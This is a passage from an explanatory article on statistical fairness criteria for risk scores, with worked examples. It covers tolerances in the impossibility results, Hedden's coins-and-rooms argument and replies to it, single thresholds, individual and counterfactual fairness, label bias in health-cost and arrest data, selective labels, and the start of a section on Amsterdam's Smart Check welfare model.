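Smola and Smola calculated the smallest tolerance needed to combine equal selection rates with equal error rates. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the decision's true and false positive rates. If base rates are 10 points apart and a decision catches 80% of cases but wrongly flags 20% of other people, the sum must be at least 6 points. When base rates differ, the minimum is zero only if the decision is unrelated to the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility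 of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which a bank shortlists 30% of applicants in both age groups, whether or not they would repay.

### Outcomes that are amounts

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a number instead of a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give an artificial example that can be applied to the fraction of a loan each borrower repays, with all fractions from 0 to 1 equally common. The score is 0.75 for everyone who will repay more than half and 0.25 for everyone else. Group A makes up 90% of the high scorers and 10% of the low scorers, and among borrowers with the same score, the fraction repaid is unrelated to group. The groups repay 70% and 30% on average, and the score is far from perfect. Yet borrowers with the same score repay the same average fraction in both groups, and borrowers who repay the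 same fraction get the same score.

This is a narrow exception. The score identifies exactly who repaid more than half, and repayment differs between the groups only in that respect. If the lender recorded only that, the score would be a perfect predictor, which the original theorems already allow. The impossibility returns if group A's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average score never changes by more than the outcome does. The example breaks the second condition, because a borrower who repays 51% scores 0.5 higher than one who repays 49%. Numerical outcomes also make it possible for a more accurate score to have a larger total.

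### Changing what people do

All of this takes base rates as given. In some settings, though, people's behavior depends partly on how an institution will treat them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law. If a favorable decision is worth $100 and complying raises the chance of getting it by 60 percentage points, everyone whose cost of complying is below $60 will comply. The institution can therefore change a group's base rate by changing what the decision is worth.

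In Penn and Patty's method, the institution first randomizes some decisions so that error rates match across groups, then sets the value of a favorable decision in each group so that base rates match. When both match, predictive values are equal too. Penn and Patty work through three cases.

| Group B's costs of complying | Value of a favorable decision | Compliance without incentives (A / B) | Compliance with them (A / B) |
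|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than A's throughout | Positive for B, zero for A | 50% / 16% | 50% / 50% |
| Higher on average, but less spread out | Positive, the same for both | 50% / 16% | 84% / 84% |
| Lower on average, and less spread out | Negative, the same for both | 50% / 84% | 16% / 16% |

In the first case, the groups get different rewards for the same decision, which many people would call unfair in itself. In the third, the institution gives both groups the same incentive, but only by discouraging compliance. The second case avoids both problems, but it requires a positive cost level that the same share of each group falls below, and an institution would have to know people's private costs to find it. The approach can't help when the behavior is in the past, as with a criminal record, or isn't a choice, as with a diagnosis.

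### Why no finite checklist can certify fairness

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria, however long, can settle whether a system is fair if the two groups' data differ in some way. This holds even when base rates are equal.

The geometric proof treats the difference between the groups' data as an arrow and each criterion as a direction. Testing a criterion measures how far the arrow extends in that direction, and the system passes if the two are at right angles. In a room, an arrow pointing straight up passes both a north–south test and an east–west test. Adding a vertical test would detect it, and these three tests together detect any arrow in the room. But data can differ in infinitely many independent ways. Two groups of loan applicants can have the same average income but a different spread, the same average and spread but more very low incomes in one group, or the same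 distribution of incomes but a different relationship between income and debt. So for any finite list of criteria, some arrow is at right angles to every direction on the list and passes every test, though a further criterion pointing along that arrow would detect it.

More tests still help. If an auditor tests the directions in which the data vary most, each test shrinks the largest difference that could remain. On COMPAS, the difference left after two such tests was too small to measure. Directions chosen this way may not match the familiar fairness criteria, though. A finite list of tests can also be complete for a limited purpose, such as when ten tests are used to compare only the averages of ten features and of their weighted sums.

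In the proof, any difference in the groups' data counts as a violated criterion, which is a strange idea of unfairness. The arrow depends only on the data, so it is just as long for a lender that approves everyone as for one that rejects every woman. The theorem is more relevant to fairness when the data are the model's own scores, because a difference that the tests miss can still produce unequal error rates at another threshold. For other data, someone has to argue that a difference matters. Men and women differ in average height, so if a lender's files included height, that would count as a violation even if the lender ignored it. In a fire service with a minimum height, the same difference would exclude more women than men from a job.

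## Is any one of the criteria the right one?

A statistical test can detect a difference between groups, but showing that the difference is unfair takes an argument. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued for most of the main criteria. They disagree partly because they are judging different things: a prediction, the decision that follows from it, or the society that produced the data.

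### Hedden's coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, defends calibration within groups, and argues that fairness requires none of the others. Hedden looks for a perfectly fair algorithm that violates a criterion, because one such case is enough to show that fairness doesn't require that criterion. Real cases are too contested for this purpose, so Hedden invents one.

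Each person in a population is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

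| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The two rooms have equal base rates, so the impossibility theorems don't explain the gaps between them. The rooms differ on every other line because the coins in room A are more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Yet nobody has grounds for complaint, because the algorithm doesn't use the room to make its predictions and no other method could be expected to predict better.

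Hedden points out that one could give the coin-flip predictions stakes by attaching prizes to them, without making them unfair. The argument also works without coins. If borrowers are sent to two rooms at random, any calibrated predictor of loan default can fail the same tests, depending on who ends up in each room.

Hedden argues more briefly for calibration. The coin example doesn't rule it out, and without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and accepts that failing another criterion can be a sign that something is wrong. Calibration can also require the algorithm to use group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A had a 0.1 coin and everyone in room B had a 0.3 coin, a score would have to depend on the room to be calibrated. Hedden would rather let the algorithm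 use group membership than give up calibration.

### Replies to Hedden

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white loan applicants all score 0.4, and 40 in each group would default, so the score is calibrated by race. Half of each group own their homes, and 10 of those 50 homeowners would default, compared with 30 of the 50 renters. A Black homeowner who scores 0.4 then belongs both to a racial group with a 40% default rate and to a group of homeowners with a 20% default rate.

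Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and each suggests a different probability. Hu notes that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group containing just the people it got wrong. Hedden's criterion concerns expected frequencies, which should rule out groups picked with hindsight, but homeowners aren't picked that way. A defender of calibration by race therefore needs a reason to single out race. The history of racial discrimination is a good reason, but it concerns society and has little to do with what scores mean.

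Another reply is that Hedden's example satisfies more than one criterion. Benjamin Eva's base rate tracking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes, requires differences in groups' average scores to match differences in their base rates. Both rooms have an average score of 0.5 and a base rate of 50%, so they pass. Every score that is calibrated within groups also passes, because its average in each group is the base rate, so Eva's criterion is weaker than calibration. One objection to it is that airports screen everyone's bags although some travelers pose more risk than others, and many people think the screening is fair because it ignores that difference.

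*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* makes the opposite objection, that Hedden should remove calibration from his list. In ordinary hiring, people don't treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and it is hard to see why an algorithm should face a stricter standard.

The coins are a poor model of machine learning, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, because each prediction needs only the label on that person's coin, while most real systems predict from other people's records. Hedden's loan version partly answers this, since its predictor could be an ordinary statistical model. But the rooms are still artificial groups, which some critics consider the main weakness. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it for that group without unreasonably worsening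 predictions for others. Their argument depends on past injustice, so an example without any doesn't refute it. Hedden shows that fairness doesn't require equal error rates everywhere, but it might still require them, or something close to them, in a particular society.

### Hellman's case for looking at errors

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman thinks that calibration and predictive parity mainly concern belief, whereas complaints of unfairness are usually about action. She imagines a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. The belief is the same in both cases, but the right action differs because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making one pay damages.

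Unequal accuracy also doesn't show who is worse off. An exam might measure men's knowledge less reliably than women's because it gives some ill-prepared men high grades. Hellman therefore compares each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate. In the COMPAS data this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. A gap like this could result if a court convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not.

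Hellman acknowledges that the same gap can arise without a double standard. In Hedden's rooms the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm applies one rule to everyone. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, starting with whether the data are accurate. Even accurate data can carry an old wrong into a new decision, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Suppose a parole board counts childhood abuse against prisoners because it predicts reoffending. The prediction may be correct, but the board is penalizing prisoners for abuse they suffered. Hellman sees this as a reason against the practice, though other reasons can outweigh it.

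Hedden and Hellman both regard a gap in error rates between groups as possible evidence of unfairness, but not as proof. They disagree about calibration. To Hedden, a miscalibrated score seems to treat people differently because of their group, while Hellman thinks it mostly leaves the person reading the score unsure what to believe.

Hedden also separates fair prediction from fair allocation. A congestion charge reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. A city could keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes instead of exempting them. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate risk score and correct its effects elsewhere, for example by using different thresholds or changing what happens to people above them. Hedden concedes that a company selling a score can't rewrite the tax code or the bail rules.

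Some philosophers resist the separation because the same error can help or hurt. Extra false positives among Black defendants seem unfair if a flag leads to jail, but not if it leads to useful services. This is a strong argument against judging error rates without knowing how the score will be used, but it doesn't show that the score itself was unfair, since the score is the same in both cases.

### One threshold for everyone

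In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that institutions should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then, in most cases, treat people with similar risk alike.

Costs and benefits determine the threshold. Let r be a person's risk, F the cost of flagging someone without the outcome and M the cost of missing someone with it. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − r)F, and not flagging has an expected cost of rM. Flagging is cheaper when

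r > F/(F + M).

If detaining a harmless person is three times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend, a judge should detain only people whose risk is above 75%. This threshold doesn't depend on group membership, though group membership may help in estimating a person's risk. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

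Using the same threshold for every group usually produces unequal error rates. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose risk of default is above 50%, and each group has 100 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with 60% risk, all refused | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants with 20% risk, all approved | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate (refused, among those who would repay) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
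| False negative rate (approved, among those who would default) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

The lender treats any two people with the same risk identically, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group A. Economists call this problem inframarginality. The threshold determines the outcome for marginal applicants, whose risk is close to it. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Hedden's rooms example shows that error rates can differ in this way even when base rates are equal.

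The lender could equalize the false positive rates by refusing 20 of the low-risk applicants in group B while still approving everyone with the same risk in group A, but this would help nobody in group A. Or it could lend to about 33 of the high-risk applicants in group A, of whom 20 would default. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) instead measures unfairness by how far a set of decisions departs from a single threshold on true risk.

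The weakness of that measure is that it depends on true risk, which nobody observes. A bank could score applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighborhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank turns away reliable Black borrowers who live in high-risk areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighborhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the example to show how little calibration guarantees. It also shows that the fairness of a common threshold depends on the risk estimates it is applied to.

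Better estimates would not satisfy critics who object that the policy accepts unequal starting points. In the table, the lender refuses 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. If group A is riskier because discrimination kept its members out of good jobs and housing, the lender's common threshold carries that disadvantage into its loan decisions. David Grant adds that reliable people in a poor group often lack the features that would show they are reliable, such as an address in a prosperous area.

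Another objection concerns the costs in the formula rather than the formula itself. Robert Long argues that the same error can hurt one group more, as when a judge sets bail too high for someone with no savings. F is then larger for that group, so the formula gives the group a higher threshold. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, questions whose costs should count. Kasy argues that most definitions of bias measure departures from what is profitable for the decision-maker, when they should measure effects on people's welfare. As course notes from the University of Toronto point out, a single threshold minimizes total expected cost, and the disagreement is about whether to accept that framework.

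Corbett-Davies and Goel allow exceptions, because different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run and a diverse class may benefit all students. In a 2023 revision of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues concentrate on such consequences. They prove that if a college values both academic preparation and diversity, common formal criteria almost always lead to a policy that does worse on both than the college could have done by pursuing them directly. One prominent definition would force the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. They advise stating the competing goals and choosing a balance, much as Petersen and Novick advised test designers in 1976. This leaves open how much weight diversity should get, which no formula in the paper can determine.

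### Similar people, similar treatment

Some definitions avoid group averages. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). For every two people x and y, it requires

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible decisions about x, D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the decision being made. For a yes-or-no loan decision, D can be the difference in the chance of approval. If d is 0.05 for two applicants, their chances of approval can differ by at most five percentage points.

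The formula rules out most ordinary thresholds. With a cutoff at 50% risk, an applicant at 49% has a 100% chance of approval and a nearly identical applicant at 51% has none. To comply, a lender has to make the probability of approval fall gradually as risk rises, which means deciding some cases by lottery. The formula permits the airport's policy of screening everyone, because it only limits how differently people can be treated.

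The hard part is choosing d. Suppose two university applicants have the same exam grade, but one attended an expensive private school and the other a school without a science teacher. They are alike if d compares grades, but not if it compares achievement relative to the teaching each received. Dwork and colleagues assumed that a suitable measure was available and suggested that it be public and open to revision. But people who disagree about fair admissions will disagree about d for the same reasons, so the formula makes their dispute more precise without settling it.

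COMPAS raises the same difficulty, because one side can say that defendants with the same score are alike, and the other can say that defendants who behaved the same way are alike. Hellman also worries that individual fairness captures the demand for rational treatment but misses the demand for treatment as an equal. If the distance measure d places most members of one group far from most members of another, the rule allows large gaps in how the groups are treated.

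### If the person had belonged to another group

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, asks whether a decision about someone would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. In symbols,

Pr(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every alternative value a′. A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other recorded features and Ŷ is the prediction. The arrow means that one sets A to the value shown and works out what else would change.

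The calculation needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what. Suppose an insurer believes that aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer flashy cars. Members of group B like flashy cars too, but aren't more aggressive than other drivers. In the insurer's model, a car's flashiness equals the driver's aggressiveness, plus 2 points if the driver is in group B. Someone in group B has a car that scores 5 for flashiness.

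1. From the observed facts, the insurer infers the driver's aggressiveness: 5 − 2 = 3.
2. It changes the driver's group to A and keeps the aggressiveness at 3.
3. It recalculates the car's flashiness, which is now 3, and the resulting price.

A price based on flashiness alone differs between the two worlds, so it is unfair by this definition even though the insurer never looks at group membership. A price based on flashiness after subtracting the 2 points for group B is fair by this definition, but the insurer has to know people's groups to calculate it.

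The test holds only the background factors fixed, here aggressiveness, and lets the effects of group membership change. Someone must therefore decide which features count as effects. For example, if a Black applicant would have had a higher income as a white person, income has to change in the imagined world too.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann think the problem is more basic. Suppose a hiring algorithm favors math majors. The usual causal model treats sex and choosing math as separate things, though sex may influence the choice. They argue that being steered toward math is part of what it is to be male in a society like ours. If so, one can't change a person's sex in the model and then ask what happens to their major, just as one can't change a square to a triangle and then ask whether it keeps its four corners.

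Naftali Weinberger defends causal tests by focusing on signals of race and sex. An employer can be sent the same résumé with a different name on it, and that experiment makes sense whatever race is. This defense supports only a narrower test, which can detect an employer who reacts to a name but doesn't reveal what the applicant's education or work history would have been had their race been different. The dispute also affects Fabian Beigang's proposal to check predictive parity and equal error rates only among people matched on everything except group, because matching on income assumes that income isn't part of what is being compared.

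### What each criterion assumes about the world

Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian traced many of these disagreements to assumptions about data in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish what a decision-maker cares about, such as ability, from what it can record, such as an exam grade. One view, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the records are a good guide to what the decision-maker cares about. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups don't differ in ability, so a gap in the records comes from how society treats them or how the exam measures them.

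Suppose a university has equal numbers of applicants from two groups and can admit 40% of them. Half of group A and 30% of group B score above the exam cutoff. On the first view, the university should admit everyone above the cutoff. On the second, the exam understates group B's ability, so the university should admit the top 40% of each group. If the second view is correct, admitting by score shuts out able people in group B. If the first is correct, equal admission rates turn away people in group A in favor of less able applicants.

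| Belief about the records | Criterion it supports |
|---|---|
| Recorded features and outcomes are reliable | Calibration with a common threshold, or individual fairness based on recorded features |
| The groups are equal, and the records distort this | Equal selection rates |
| Recorded outcomes are reliable, but the score makes costlier mistakes about one group | Equal error rates |
| Group membership affects the features, and those effects should not count | Counterfactual fairness |

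Equal error rates fall between the two views. McNamara (2019) points out in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* that when an imperfect system has equal error rates, the gap in selection rates is smaller than the recorded gap in outcomes. The size of the reduction depends on the system's accuracy, not on how much of the recorded gap anyone believes is real.

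The two views also leave out a common case, in which accurate records show a difference caused by injustice. If discrimination has left one group with less wealth, its members may really be more likely to default. Equal approval rates would then give more of them loans they can't repay, while a common threshold would keep more of them from borrowing. The disagreement here is about who should bear the burden of past wrongs, and knowing every applicant's exact risk wouldn't settle it.

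When the records themselves are in doubt, evidence can help only partly. The university can't compare grades with ability, because it has no record of ability. It could check whether students from the two groups with the same exam grade later earn the same degree results, but it would have to assume that the degree results are accurate.

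## How does the outcome chosen for prediction change the result?

Apart from equal selection rates, the main group fairness criteria all compare a system's output with Y, the true outcome. In practice, Y is the recorded outcome, or label, such as the degree results a university uses to check its entrance exam. If the labels in the training and test data contain the same mistake, a model can learn it and still score well on the test data.

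*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) demonstrates this with models that outline parts of a picture. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels and kept the correct ones for comparison. On one set of face photographs, raising corruption from 50% to 75% shrank the accuracy gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, while the real gap, measured against the correct labels, grew from 5.5 to 17.0.

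*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that flipping even a small share of one group's labels can widen the gap in true positive rates. With fairly weak label bias, a disadvantaged group could be better off if the developer left its records out of the training data. The harm was greatest in datasets where other features reveal group membership, so removing the protected attribute does little to prevent it.

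### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

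The program is for people with serious health needs, but the algorithm predicts the next year's medical spending. Whether the algorithm looks biased depends on whether an auditor checks it against health needs or spending.

| Patients compared | Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | Average cost | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Top 5% of scores | Average cost | $35,541 | $34,059 |
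| 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for cost but not for health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

Both results can hold because equally ill patients do not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients. An algorithm that predicted every patient's spending to the dollar would therefore typically score a Black patient below an equally ill white patient. Better prediction reduces the conflict between fairness criteria, but it would not help here because the algorithm predicts spending rather than illness.

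All of these patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to reach a doctor or take time off work. Trust may matter too. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and those with Black doctors accepted more preventive care.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

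| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The same paper's better-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a separate simulation. In that simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used patients' actual illnesses, information no model would have in advance, so a new label alone would probably not produce the same rise.

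The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84% to 7,758.

Predicting cost made some sense, because the program partly aims to save money and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so if Black patients have less access to care, the count could still understate their needs.

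### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts use risk scores such as COMPAS to predict crime, but developers usually train and test them on arrests. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom commit an offense. Police arrest 75% of the offenders in group A and 50% in group B, so the recorded base rates are 30% and 20%. In both groups, a system flags 60% of offenders and 20% of everyone else, and an offender's chance of arrest doesn't depend on whether the system flags them.

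| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, measured on offenses | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value, measured on offenses | 67% | 67% |
| False positive rate, measured on arrests | 26% | 30% |
| Predictive value, measured on arrests | 50% | 33% |

The flags satisfy all the main group criteria when measured on offenses. An auditor with only arrest records would conclude that the flags are too harsh on group B, which police arrest less often. The developer might respond by recalibrating the score to arrests, which gives flagged people a score of 0.50 in group A and 0.33 in group B. With a threshold of 0.4, the system then flags only people in group A, including 120 who committed no offense.

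This change would look like progress if accuracy were measured on arrests, where the share of correct predictions rises from 69% to 75%, but the share falls from 72% to 66% when measured on offenses. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make a similar argument in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* against the view that fairer risk scores endanger the public. That view uses lost accuracy to measure the danger, which is unreliable if the arrest data are biased. Their argument undermines existing estimates of the danger, but it can't establish that there is none because, as they acknowledge, reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes.

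Unequal recording can also hide a difference in offending. If 400 people in group A offend and police arrest 50% of them, while 250 people in group B offend and police arrest 80%, each group has 200 arrests, and the base rates look equal if the groups are the same size.

When arrests are used to measure offending, the direction of the error depends on the offense. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) found that among men who reported committing drug offenses or driving drunk in a national survey, Black and Hispanic men had higher arrest rates than white men. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite for violent crime. In about 3.5 million incidents known to police in 16 US states, each with one victim and one offender, police made an arrest in 56% of cases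 with a white offender and 42% of cases with a Black offender.

Geography explains much of that gap. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assault cases were Black, and police made an arrest in 26% of those cases. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and police made an arrest in 54% of cases. Within each area, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. These data leave out unreported crimes, so they can't show the full difference between offending and arrests.

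Zilka and colleagues also estimated how unequal arrest rates affect a test for bias. They used four risk tools to score 10,000 people with records in Harris County, Texas. On a 100-point scale, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. But if police are less likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, a white person has probably committed more offenses than a Black person with the same number of arrests.

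The researchers therefore tried to match people on offenses. They divided arrests by the estimated arrest rate, so 10 arrests at a rate of 5% would imply 200 offenses. They then assigned the unrecorded offenses at random, with a higher chance for people with more arrests. The gap between Black and white people grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. These figures depend on national arrest rates applied to one county and on a guess about who committed the unrecorded offenses, although a gap remained when the researchers varied that guess.

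### Outcomes that nobody sees

Labels can be missing as well as wrong. A lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan, and a court sees reoffending before trial only among people it released. Researchers call these selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records predicts outcomes for people whom someone has already selected, a narrower group than its users want predictions for.

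The missing outcomes can badly mislead an auditor. Suppose two groups of loan applicants, A and B, each contain 400 homeowners, 5% of whom would default, and 600 renters, 25% of whom would. Loan officers approved 80% of both homeowners and renters in group A. In group B they approved 75% of homeowners but only a sixth of renters. The lender now uses the records of approved applicants to test a new model, which would refuse every renter.

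| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners approved | 320 | 300 |
| Renters approved | 480 | 100 |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 17% | 10% |
| Default rate among all applicants | 17% | 17% |
| False positive rate among approved applicants | 54% | 21% |
| False positive rate among all applicants | 54% | 54% |

The model treats the groups identically, but in the lender's records it seems to refuse reliable borrowers in group A more than twice as often as in group B. The loan officers turned away most of group B's renters, including many who would have repaid, so they are missing from the count of the model's mistakes. As a result, the model appears to favor group B, the group that the officers treated worse.

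Group A's figures are correct even though a fifth of its applicants are missing, because the officers approved homeowners and renters at the same rate. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves a general version of this. If a person's chance of being in the data depends only on their group, a gap in true positive rates is the same in the data as in the full population, so a developer can use the data to correct it. If inclusion also depends on other features, as when police stops vary by precinct as well as race, unfairness can remain after the correction.

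How much an auditor can recover depends on what they assume. With no assumptions, they can calculate only the lowest and highest possible false positive rates for each group. If all of group B's refused renters would have defaulted and all of its refused homeowners would have repaid, the model's false positive rate for group B is 16%. In the opposite case, it is 67%. The range for group A is 48% to 61%, so the auditor can't tell from the records which group the model treats worse.

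Ranges like these can still be useful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that an auditor can sometimes find a replacement model that is more accurate for both groups, without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are. It also shows how to get exact answers by assuming that labels are missing at random, meaning that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features would repay at the same rate. In the example, each approved renter in group B then represents six renters who applied, and the estimated false positive rate returns to 54%. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on something outside the file that predicts default, such as an applicant's answers in an interview.

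*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews other methods, which use differences between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges almost at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 70. A researcher can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released, remove the 20 with the highest risk scores, and compare reoffending among the remaining 70 and the strict judge's 70. This provides no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

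Another method assumes that applicants whom almost every decision-maker rejects would have had bad outcomes, so any prejudice the decision-makers share would be built into the labels. A lender can also approve some applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, but it has to accept some extra defaults.

### A hiring experiment with equally qualified groups

In hiring, researchers can control applicants' qualifications through an audit study, in which they send employers fictitious applications that differ systematically only in a protected attribute. One such US study sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings, with applicants aged about 30, 50 or 65. Employers called back 19% of the youngest applicants and 14% of the two older groups combined. Age is the likely cause of the difference because the applications did not otherwise differ systematically. A callback is still a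 subjective label, since it records an employer's opinion. Amsterdam's welfare data, in the next section, also have subjective labels.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict these callbacks, as an employer might to automate screening. They then tried a common remedy, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model selected the top 16% of applicants. The researchers compared false positive rates, meaning the share of applicants labeled "no callback" that each model selected.

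They ran this comparison twice, with the original test labels and with corrected ones. To correct the labels, they estimated how much being young raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They then changed some young applicants' callbacks to rejections, and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the two groups had the same callback rate.

With the original labels, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on the rebalanced data seemed to favor older applicants by 3.1 percentage points. With the corrected labels, it favored younger applicants by 4.2 points. A neural network favored younger applicants by 9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%.

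Sariola and colleagues reduced the random forest's gap to 1.7 points by correcting the training labels as well. That comparison favors their method, because the same procedure produced the labels used to test it. To find older applicants who lost a callback because of their age, the procedure should choose those whom being young would have helped most, but the published steps choose those it would have helped least. This may be a misprint, but it matters if the researchers' code does the same.

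The audit study shows the average effect of age on callbacks, but not which applicants gained or lost one because of it. The measured gap in false positive rates depends on which applicants' labels are changed to remove that effect. In an example from the paper, 100 young and 100 older applicants have "no callback" labels, and a model wrongly selects 30 of the young applicants and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. The researchers then change 20 young applicants' labels from "callback" to "no callback" and 20 older applicants' labels from "no callback" to "callback". If the model had selected 15 of the 20 in each group, as the paper supposes, the gap grows to 31 points. If it had selected none of them, both false positive rates become 25% and the gap disappears.

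## What happens when a system is tested on one population and used on another?

A model trained on selective labels may later score people very unlike those in its training data. The people a system is used on are its target population. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and the model's apparent bias changed direction between the early tests and live use.

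Much of what is known about Smart Check comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that got the code through a public records request. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them totals for each group.

### How the model worked

Amsterdam caseworkers screen each welfare application and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped Smart Check would take over the first screening and send investigators fewer applications, with errors in a larger share of them.

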